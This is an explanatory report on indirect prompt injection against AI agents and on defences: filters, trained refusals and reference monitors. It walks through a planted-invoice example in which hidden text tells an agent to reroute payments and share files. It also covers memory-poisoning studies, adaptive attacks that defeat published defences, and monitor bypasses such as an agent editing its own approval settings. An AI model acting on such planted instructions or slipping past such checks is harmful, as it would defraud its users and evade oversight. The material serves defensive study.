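# The limits of preventive defences for AI agents, and the containment of compromised actions

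## How AI agents are hijacked, and the kinds of defence

An AI agent is an AI model, nearly always a large language model, that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. The tools may search the web, read and send mail, edit files, run code or move money. Organisations are connecting agents to their mailboxes, document stores and payment systems, and each connection gives outsiders a new way to attack. Someone with no account on those systems can still write an email or a web page that the agent will read. If the agent follows instructions in that text, the writer can use the agent's permissions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

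Defenders can try to stop a hijacking attack before it does harm. They can also assume that some attacks will succeed, and design the system so that a hijacked agent can do little, cannot mislead other agents and causes only damage that people can undo. Both approaches have weaknesses, some of which appear only when an attacker adapts to the defence.

### The agent loop

A user gives the agent a task. The model receives the task, along with standing instructions from the operator and a list of available tools, and writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details to pass to it, such as a recipient and a message. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes this cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating state. The cycle repeats until the agent meets its goal, uses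 up its budget or refuses to continue.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the model. An attack typically needs a retrieval tool to bring in the attacker's text and an execution tool to carry out the instructions in it.

Agents are vulnerable because at every step the model reads a single stream of text, its context, which holds the operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned. Developers label the parts and train models to give some of them more weight, but the labels are part of the same stream, and models learn to defer to them without any software enforcing it. Traditional programs, as Kim and colleagues point out, use programming languages, type systems and access controls to regulate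 where data may go, but in an agent any input can influence any output. An injected instruction can therefore change which tool the model picks, the values it fills in, or how it interprets earlier results, according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026).

The author of a web page may decide what the page contains, and the provider of a tool may decide what data it returns, but neither has authority over the user's task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a mismatch of authority in this sense, and traces the early demonstrations to work by Greshake and colleagues in 2023.

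### An office assistant and a planted invoice

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent as an office assistant. The agent reads incoming mail, pays invoices of up to 5,000 dollars without approval, and shares files from the company drive. It also keeps notes between sessions, including each supplier's bank account. An invoice for 1,800 dollars arrives, apparently from a regular supplier. The attached document contains instructions, which a person would not notice, for any AI system processing the invoice to record a new bank account for the supplier and share the contracts folder with an outside address.

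This assistant is an attractive target because it has all three parts of what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, illustrates the trifecta with a similar email agent. The assistant's payment limit offers some protection, though perhaps less than it appears to. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

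Attackers have already tried something close to the planted invoice. On 22 October 2026 the email-security company Sublime Security observed a campaign of fake invoices for around 88,000 dollars (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). The visible message pressured a financial controller in the usual way. A hidden instruction told any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its attachment to an address that looked like part of the target's accounts department. A busy office might make a narrow request like this of an agent many times a day. Trent says attacks of this type are in an experimental phase, but the security company Barracuda has also found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

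### The stages of an attack

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on malicious attacks against agents and divided an attack into six stages.

The attack begins with insertion, when the attacker puts misleading content somewhere the agent may look. In the invoice example, this takes one email and no access to the model, the assistant or the firm's network. Exposure follows when the assistant opens the message, perhaps because its user has asked it to deal with the morning's email. The attack stops before this stage if the invoice goes to the junk folder.

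The third stage is interpretation. The model reads the planted lines alongside the genuine request and may treat them as facts about the invoice or as instructions. Models vary a good deal in how they respond. When Sublime Security tested several models on its October campaign, some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the message.

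At the action stage, the assistant issues tool calls that share the folder and pay the money into the wrong account. Until then the attack was only text, which a defender could have discarded without losing anything.

Persistence and spread come next, though not every attack gets that far. The assistant may write the false bank details into its notes, where they will misdirect the next payment as well. It may also put a summary of the invoice in a shared folder, where a colleague's agent reads it. Defenders carry out the last stage, which is detection, containment and recovery. Someone notices the missing money, cuts off the assistant's access and works out what else it touched.

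### When insertion and action lie days apart

The invoice could do all its damage within a minute, and many attacks work that way. Truong-Le and colleagues count 28 in which the attacker plants instructions in external content and the agent acts on them as soon as it processes that content. Attacks through memory or stored documents behave differently. Of the 34 in the review, 31 take effect only when the agent later retrieves or recalls the poisoned material. (The counts describe the research literature. They are not a measure of how often anyone uses these attacks.)

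Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied such delayed attacks on assistants that keep a persistent memory, a store of facts and preferences that carries over between conversations. Their attacker controls only a document that the assistant will read. The attacker cannot see or edit the memory and takes no part in the later conversation. Three things must then happen. The assistant has to write the false memory, a later request has to bring it back into the context, and the model has to act on it. The chance of success is a product:

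P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(used, given written and retrieved)

A defence that brings any one factor close to zero therefore defeats the whole attack, however high the other two are.

To measure the first factor, Pulipaka and colleagues paired documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories that an attacker might want to plant. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, with only 15 successes in the 200 cases aimed at the agent's later actions. They measured the other factors in new conversations that no longer contained the original document. Once the assistant had retrieved a poisoned memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. When all three steps were combined in a set-up where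 a separate program manages the memory, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour as intended in 41.0 to 73.9% of conversational tests. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that every step can succeed without the attacker being present.

Other experiments put unrelated sessions between planting the malicious instruction and triggering it. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), an inbound email plants a dormant entry in the agent's memory. When the user later raises a sensitive subject such as tax or health, the entry makes the agent send personal information to the attacker. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses this benchmark to test a protected form of memory, describes a variable number of harmless sessions in between. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) always uses four sessions, with one to plant the instruction, two ordinary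 ones, and one to trigger it. The experimenters wipe the conversation history between sessions, because otherwise the agent could reread the instruction there and the experiment would not test memory.

These gaps are counted in sessions, but they could last for days or weeks, because an entry stays in memory until someone removes it. The office assistant could note the false bank account on Monday and pay into it at the end of the month, in a session where every message it reads is genuine. A filter that examines one exchange at a time cannot connect the two events, because the attacker has finished planting the false entry before the payment begins, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) observes.

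### What counts as a compromise

A compromised or hijacked agent is pursuing an attacker's goal. A compromised action is a tool call that serves the attacker's goal, whether or not the rules permit it. If the office assistant pays 1,800 dollars to a thief, the action is compromised even though the assistant has permission to pay that amount and the payment is within its limit.

Researchers need a more precise rule for experiments, such as the one in *CounterSteer* (2026), which counts two outcomes as compromise. In the first, the agent calls a tool the attacker chose, with the attacker's content in the call. Sharing the contracts folder would be an example. In the second, the agent calls the proper tool but puts the attacker's content in a field the attacker was targeting. Paying a real invoice into the wrong account would be an example. If planted text only ends up in some other call, as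 when the assistant quotes the strange lines in a note to its user, the experimenters record it but do not count it as compromise.

An agent can also take a compromised action without being hijacked. For example, it may pay a forged invoice that contains no instructions. Kim and colleagues list such false data separately from injected instructions, and a defence that looks only for instructions will miss it.

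A failed injection is one of three other events that resemble a compromise. The planted text reaches the model, but the agent carries on with the user's task. Such cases lower the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

A model can also make an error with no attacker involved. The assistant might transpose two digits and pay 8,100 dollars for an invoice of 1,800, if nothing enforces the limit. In a payment log this can look much like theft. The distinction still matters for judging defences, because only attackers look for gaps in a control. However, attackers can also exploit model errors. Models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register malicious packages under those names and wait for an agent to install them.

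In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and tries to make the model break its rules, whereas in indirect prompt injection the user is usually the victim. The hijackings discussed here come from outsiders who control only what the agent reads.

### Five kinds of control

Truong-Le and colleagues sort safeguards into five kinds by what they do about an attack. The examples apply each kind to the office assistant.

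| Kind of control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Stops a compromise or a harmful action before it happens | A program outside the model refuses payments to unverified bank accounts |
| Detective | Picks out suspicious content or behaviour | Staff get an alert when the assistant shares a folder with an unfamiliar address |
| Containment | Limits the harm a compromised agent can do | The assistant's login opens the invoices folder and nothing else |
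| Corrective | Removes or repairs corrupted state | Staff delete the false bank details from the assistant's notes |
| Recovery | Supports the response after the incident | Staff trace the affected payments in the log, revoke the shared link and warn the supplier |

Preventive controls make up more than half of the safeguards in the review. The last two kinds are hard to tell apart, and "recovery" on its own here means all the work of restoring a sound state, including corrective work and the repair of effects outside the agent.

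The classification of safeguards is less settled than a table makes it look. Two members of the team classified safeguards independently, and they agreed on the kind of control for 69% of the 165 that could be compared. Least privilege (giving a component only the permissions its task needs) and human approval (having a person confirm an action before it runs) are especially hard to classify. Truong-Le and colleagues put both under containment, yet they put "permission design" under prevention. Kim and colleagues instead treat least privilege as a guide for designs that are secure from the start, and human approval as protection at run time. The Frontier Model Forum recommends narrow permissions to reduce the blast radius, meaning everything a compromised agent can read, change or trigger.

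These authors name the measures differently, but they do not disagree about how the measures work. A missing permission stops a harmful call and also limits what a hijacked agent can reach. Least privilege and human approval are preventive controls when the question is whether an attack reaches its goal at all, and containment when the question is how much an already hijacked agent can still do. If the firm requires a person to confirm every new bank account, that rule may prevent the theft of the 1,800 dollars, but the assistant can still share the contracts folder.

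## What an adaptive attacker does to a defence that passed its tests

Many preventive controls depend on a model recognising an attack. The firm with the office assistant might buy a filter that screens incoming mail for planted instructions, or rely on a model that its developer has trained to ignore them. Developers often test these learned defences on a set of known attacks and report that almost none succeed. When researchers attacked many of the same defences with methods chosen to beat them, most failed by a wide margin.

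### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

In a fixed test, researchers collect attack texts that worked on earlier models, run them all against the new defence and count the successes, without rewriting the attacks that fail. An adaptive attacker rewrites failed attacks using what they know about the defence and what they can learn from each failure. How well this works depends on their knowledge, the feedback they receive, the number of tries they have and the resources each try takes.

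*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access an attacker may have to a model. With full access, the attacker can inspect the model's internal workings and calculate how a change of wording would alter its output. With partial access, the attacker can submit text and see numerical scores for the possible outputs. With the least access, the attacker sees only the finished output. Security researchers conventionally assume that attackers also know how the defence works, so that its strength doesn't depend on keeping its design secret.

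A score helps an attacker more than a bare refusal does because it can show that a failed attempt came close. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes tests in which the simulated attacker cannot see the user's conversation but receives a probability score for each candidate injection. A thief who mails a false invoice would normally learn much less, only whether the money arrives, and that may take weeks.

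Limits on attempts and cost probably matter more to real attackers than to researchers. For example, a mail provider can block a sender after a few suspicious messages. Nasr and colleagues set such limits aside and gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to test whether each defence could be broken at all. They did not measure how much that would cost. In their view, a defence is not secure in the way good encryption is if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it within a day.

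### Twelve defences, attacked again

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 recent defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. All of the team's attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the best and uses them to produce the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways:

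- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to estimate which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for language models, because a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks and rewards it according to how well they work.
- Evolutionary search has a language model produce variations on the most promising attacks over many generations.
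- In human red-teaming, people write the attacks. More than 500 took part in an online contest.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds markers or wording that point the model to the text it should obey | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%. RPO: 96–98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%. StruQ: every case tested. MetaSecAlign: 96% |
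| Filtering | Uses a separate model to screen inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check and relies on the attacker not knowing about it | Data Sentinel: every case tested. MELON: 76–95% |

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while attackers try to redirect them. The benchmark's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and evolutionary search raised that rate to more than 95%. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

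The successful attacks suggest why the defences failed. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not forget the request. This helps little when the planted text presents the malicious step as something the user's task requires. Similarly, many of the texts that got past filters read like routine office procedure, and a filter strict enough to catch those would also block a lot of harmless mail.

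MELON, a more ingenious defence, runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the instruction behind it presumably came from the tool output, and MELON raises an alarm. Evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this design, because some of its candidates happened to work only in the normal run. When the attacker knew the design and could aim for that effect, the rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped some attacks, but well under half.

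People did even better than the automated methods. Contestants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The contestants' figure pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so it does not mean that a typical person is a better attacker than the algorithm.

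Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so a rate of 71% for one defence and 96% for another does not show which is stronger. RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks rather than injection. The results are worst-case by design, because the team picked the attack it thought most likely to work against each defence and gave attackers of the filters the filter's confidence score after every try. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one component of a defence, because they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks.

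### Other adaptive tests

A different team had reached a similar result a few months earlier. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences built specifically for agents and bypassed all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%.

Both studies needed experts to design the attacks, but a shortage of such experts may not protect ordinary firms. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* instead used AI coding assistants such as Claude Code, which read a defence's source code, worked out its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them in ordinary language. The assistants raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence called DRIFT. The method requires the defence's code, which an outsider may not have if the defence is proprietary.

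In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li isolated the effect of giving an attacker more rounds. In their 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another. The attacker sees the defender's earlier responses and can change its approach, while the defender has no memory of previous rounds. An office assistant that handles each email separately is in much the same position as the defender. The attacker's success rate was between 0 and 1% when only its first turn counted, and between 8.3 and 19.0% with 15 rounds.

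Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them did alone. A developer who tests with a single attacking model will therefore probably miss many weaknesses.

Average success rates for attackers can also obscure a model's weaknesses. Attackers had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The estimates for that scenario are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 36 to 80% for Opus and 1 to 30% for GPT-5.4. Even so, the ranking of the models varied considerably between scenarios, so a firm choosing a model to handle its email would learn more from tests on email than from an overall score.

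### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A low success rate per try can still be a high risk if the attacker has many tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, an attacker has a 63% chance of success after 100 tries and a 95% chance after 300. In general, reaching 95% takes about 3/p tries. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the number of tries needed to about 3,000, which is a real gain, but an attacker who can keep trying will still eventually succeed.

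The formula makes the strong assumption that tries are independent, and if they aren't, it can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from feedback does better than the formula predicts. Suppose the chance of success is 1% on the first try and rises by one percentage point with each further try. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is then 43%, compared with under 10% if each try had a 1% chance.

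The formula can also overestimate the attacker's success, because some targets are harder than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are immune to an attack and that it succeeds against the other half 2% of the time on each try. The average rate is still 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker will have succeeded on only 43% of tasks, and that share can never exceed 50%.

Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 look more like this second case. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, tests by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rate after 100 attempts was much lower, perhaps because some of the test scenarios were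 very hard to exploit, but the attacks still succeeded in most cases.

The same arithmetic applies to the 15-round experiment. If the first-turn rate was 1%, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed 14% of the time, within the range that Jain and colleagues observed. Their result shows that a test limited to one turn badly understates the risk. It is weaker evidence that the attackers learned much from the defender's responses, since repetition alone could explain much of the increase.

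Attempts also stop being independent when an attacker sends one message to many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an injection that works can compromise every agent that summarises the same email, across a thousand inboxes. If a thousand independent attempts each had a 1% chance of success, the attacker could expect about ten successes and would almost certainly get at least one. If the same text either works on every copy of the model or on none, the attacker instead has a 1% chance of compromising all thousand. The expected number of victims is the same, but compromising all thousand at once is much worse for whoever has to respond.

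### How recent models perform

System cards, the safety documents that AI companies publish with their models, now include some tests of this kind. The rates below come from Anthropic's cards, as reported by VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 and by The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for the other models. They are for models released before Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and may not apply to those models.

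| Model | Test | Tries allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, without extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, without extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, without extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
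| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios. In September 2026 it called Fable 5.1 its most robust model on the external injection benchmark, which implies an attack success rate below 2.0% if the benchmark had not changed. The injection tests for Fable 5.1 included a feature of the finished product that may have the older Opus 4.8 answer instead when a safety classifier blocks a request.

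These are large improvements on the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, and the progress looks real. But Opus 4.6's results depended heavily on its task. It resisted every attack in a coding environment, yet gave way in most cases when it operated a screen and the attacker had 200 tries. OpenAI's results varied with the route of the attack. GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports, but attacks through tools and external content, the kind an office assistant faces, succeeded more often.

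A rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog quoting the Fable 5 system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The 0.41% could be the share of individual attempts that succeed, in which case an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. It could also be the share of scenarios that attackers break within 200 attempts, which would mean the model is close to immune.

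If 200 independent attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 129 failed attempts and no successes, the limit is about 2.3%. These limits apply only to attacks like those tested, and somebody may invent a better one.

In the related field of jailbreaks, newer models still find adaptive attacks harder to resist than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over several attempts. In an earlier version of the study, the strongest adaptive method succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests.

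### Does a persistent attacker always win?

Some people conclude from this record that learned filters and trained refusals will always give way to a persistent attacker. The argument needs four premises:

1. Every useful learned defence has gaps, meaning texts that get past it and still redirect the agent.
2. An attacker can find a gap by trying texts and observing the results.
3. The attacker can afford as many tries as this takes.
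4. Further training does not close the gaps faster than attackers find new ones.

We can expect gaps in any useful defence because an instruction can be worded in endless ways and training covers only a sample of them. Some malicious instructions are also indistinguishable from legitimate ones unless the reader knows who wrote them. The claim is limited to useful defences because a filter could avoid gaps by blocking all mail. The experimental support is strong, since Nasr and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues found gaps in every defence they tested. But they tested only some defences, and one with a different design might not have gaps.

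Whether attackers can find the gaps depends on what they know, and many experiments arguably give them too much information. Real attackers seldom see a filter's confidence score and may not know which filter a firm uses, so there is some reason to doubt that they would match the highest success rates. The general conclusion is less affected, because the attack on MELON usually worked without knowledge of the defence, and contestants with limited information and feedback succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues evaluated.

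The weakest premise seems to be that the attacker has unlimited tries. If a mail system blocks a sender after five attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per try succeeds less than 5% of the time. Even without a block, the cost of repeated tries can make an attack unprofitable. At 1% per try, a success takes 100 tries on average. If each try costs 2 dollars in computing and labour, stealing the 1,800-dollar invoice payment costs an average of 200 dollars, which leaves a large profit. At 0.05% per try, it costs an average of 4,000 dollars, which is more than the payment is worth.

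Attackers can get around both limits, however. They can use many sender addresses, and if the assistant runs on a publicly available model, they can practise on their own account, where the firm does not see the failures. They can also reuse a text that works, so an attack that costs 4,000 dollars to develop is a good investment against a thousand firms that use the same assistant, even though it would be a bad one against a single small firm. Limits on the number of tries therefore work best when the attacker cannot copy the defence and practise on it.

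The most important objection to the argument as a whole is that better training can make models more resistant to attack. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on injections generated by an automated attacker, teaching it to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. SecurityWeek reports that in one email scenario, the success rate of an adaptive attack that needed no knowledge of the model's internals fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The later fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also supports the objection.

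Nasr and colleagues describe how, in image recognition, training on a fixed set of manipulated images gave models little protection, but generating new attacks against a model throughout its training made it meaningfully more robust to the kinds of attack used. Language models may gain less from this method, because it is harder to specify in advance everything that a person might write in an email. It is also unclear whether developers can retrain quickly enough in practice.

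The experiments prove that particular defences fail under particular conditions, because one working attack is enough to show a gap. The arithmetic proves that an attacker with a fixed, non-zero chance per try and unlimited independent tries will eventually succeed. It remains a conjecture that every future learned defence will leave real attackers such a chance within their budgets. OpenAI made a similar informed judgement in December 2025, when, The Decoder reports, it acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The opposite claim, that a model is now immune, is no better established, because even an extensive test that finds no attack doesn't prove that none exists.

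## Access control: rules enforced outside the model

A persistent attacker can keep rewording an attack to get past filters and trained refusals, because their decisions depend on how a model reads the attacker's words. With access control, someone with authority over the system writes a policy, a set of rules stating which actions and data flows are allowed, and ordinary software outside the model checks each tool call against it. Even if a planted invoice completely deceives the model, the software will block payment to an account that the policy rules out.

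### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a program that stands between an untrusted component and whatever needs protection, and permits or rejects each request before anything happens. The thinking behind it is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The two that matter most here are least privilege and complete mediation, which means checking every action, with no way around the check.

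*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, applies these principles to agents. It recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, without assuming anything about how it will behave. The monitor checks only the requested action, so it treats a bad tool call the same way whether an injection or an ordinary error caused it. The monitor can consist of several checkpoints, such as one for mail and one for payments, as long as together they cover everything the agent can do.

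The paper also calls for tamper resistance, meaning that the untrusted component cannot alter the monitor or its rules. The coding agent Amp lacked this protection because it could edit its own settings file. An injected instruction could therefore make Amp add commands to the list of those that ran without approval.

### A policy for the office assistant

The firm with the office assistant could begin with a short policy. It would need a register of suppliers' bank accounts that only finance staff can edit, because anyone who can mislead the assistant could change the assistant's own notes.

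| Tool call | When the monitor allows it |
|---|---|
| Read mail or the invoices folder | Always |
| Write in the assistant's notes | Always |
| Pay an invoice | The amount is at most 5,000 dollars and the account matches the supplier's entry in the register |
| Change the register | Never |
| Share a file or folder | The recipient works at the firm |
| Anything else | Never |

The planted invoice for 1,800 dollars arrives, and the model treats everything in it as genuine. The assistant writes the new bank account in its notes, which the monitor allows. It then tries to pay the invoice into that account. The amount is within the limit, but the monitor blocks the payment because the account does not match the register. The monitor also blocks the assistant's attempt to share the contracts folder with the outside address. The firm loses no money or documents, but somebody still has to find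 and remove the false entry in the notes.

The monitor compares an account number with a register and never reads the invoice. The chance of a forbidden payment is therefore zero, however many times the attacker rewrites the invoice.

The guarantee covers only actions the policy forbids. Correct rules can still allow harmful payments, such as paying an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier.

### Three conditions for the guarantee

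The zero result depends on a correct policy, a check on every path and a monitor that works as intended. Any one of these can fail even when the other two work.

A small mistake in the policy can let an attack through. If the payment rule compared the account with the assistant's notes instead of the register, a monitor working as designed would approve the theft because the account would match the attacker's false entry.

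Unchecked paths are easy to overlook in a large system. If the office assistant can also operate a web browser that is logged in to the firm's bank, a monitor on the payment tool will not detect a transfer made on the bank's website. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026, without an outside attacker. Agents in internal tests could not connect to the internet directly, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, and that service made outside requests on their behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this incident as a failure of complete mediation and other principles.

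Monitors also have bugs. Many coding agents check each command against a list of text patterns, which is brittle because the same action can be written in many ways. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a fault that appeared in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026. When a request joined several commands together, the software checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands and ran the rest unchecked.

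Developers can at least find and repair such faults with ordinary software engineering methods, because they can read an explicit rule, test it and sometimes prove properties of it. If enforcement stays the same, narrowing what a policy permits cannot allow an action that the policy already blocked, whereas retraining a filter might.

### Why fixed permissions suit agents badly

Access control works best when people know in advance what a program is for. A phone app has a fixed job, so its developer can choose the permissions it needs from a standard list, and the user can review them when installing it. An agent receives its job in ordinary language, and the job may be different every time.

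On Monday the owner of the firm asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices. On Tuesday the owner asks it to send a supplier's contract to the firm's new solicitor, whose address is in a recent email. The policy above forbids this. If the firm changes the rule to allow any outside recipient, instructions planted in an invoice can make the assistant send the contracts folder to an attacker. Permissions broad enough for every job are much too broad for any single job, so least privilege seems to require a new policy for each request.

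Even that may not be enough, because the work changes as it proceeds. The solicitor might reply that an appendix is missing, and it might be in a folder nobody expected the assistant to need. Users want agents to pick up new information and act on it, and indirect prompt injection exploits this flexibility.

The benchmark *AgentDyn* (2026) has tasks that change in this way. With GPT-4o as the model, an undefended agent under attack completed about half the tasks, much as it did on the older benchmark AgentDojo. Most of the defended agents completed more than half the tasks on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn every defended agent that used GPT-4o completed far fewer than the undefended one. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one might cope better with the restrictions. The drop still suggests that defences can look practical on AgentDojo partly because its tasks are predictable.

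Access control also has to bridge what security researchers call a semantic gap. The owner thinks in terms of contracts and trusted advisers, while the monitor processes file names, addresses and commands, so someone has to translate between them.

### Policies written by a model

A language model can translate the user's request into rules. In the setup that *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) tests, Progent has a model list the allowed tools and some constraints on their use. DRIFT also builds constraints from the request, and adds a validation step while the agent works. An attacker cannot influence rules that the model writes before it sees any outside text. Revising the rules later is riskier, because a model that decides during the task whether to relax a rule is again a learned defence. AI coding assistants have written successful attacks tailored to defences including DRIFT.

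Models can also get the rules wrong with no attacker present. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined policies that a model had written in a single attempt in Rego, a programming language for access rules. Of the policies meant to forbid something, 62.5% did so incorrectly. When access was supposed to depend on who owned a record, 60% of the policies left that condition out. In a typical error, permission for "the assigned nurse" became permission for every nurse. Such policies run without errors, so a user might not notice the mistake. The single attempt was a baseline for a more careful method, so a good system would probably have lower error rates.

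Vague rules also leave room for subtler attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that forge details the agent relies on, such as the identity of a comment's author, instead of planting instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent using GPT-5.2 and 22.2% when Progent protected it. Progent stopped an attack when its policy constrained the forged value, but the policy often left that value unconstrained.

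Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, measured how much depends on who writes the policy. Their system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and refine it over many passes. On each pass, CoDA finds the sensitive parts of a tool call, such as the tool's name or the recipient, and suppresses any value the policy does not permit. If the user asked to share a report with Alice, the final tool call cannot contain any other recipient. CoDA enforces its rules while the model is writing rather than at a separate checkpoint, but the rules are just as fixed.

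The test used an adaptive attacker with 100 tries per scenario. After each try, the attacker saw what the agent had done, and a second model criticised the attempt so that the attacker could improve the next one. The attack success rate was 0% with policies that people had checked and revised over several rounds. This was true for both diffusion models tested and all four parts of AgentDojo, which cover banking, the messaging service Slack, travel and office work. When a language model wrote the policies in one attempt, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the others.

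The zero follows partly from the design. If a policy forbids what the attacker wants and the enforcement works, no wording can succeed, so the result mainly confirms that the enforcement works. The 10% is more informative. These policies were also finished before the agent read any outside text, so the attacker presumably found harmful actions that the model had not forbidden. A firm could avoid many such gaps by having people check every policy, but this is hardly practical for an assistant that handles dozens of requests a day.

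### From intent to formal rule

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a translation of the user's words into a formal policy is correct if, in every situation the agent could reach, the policy allows exactly the actions that the user's words would allow. Nobody can test this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. The paper divides the difficulty into three open research problems. To illustrate them, suppose the owner tells the assistant to pay the firm's regular suppliers and send nothing sensitive outside.

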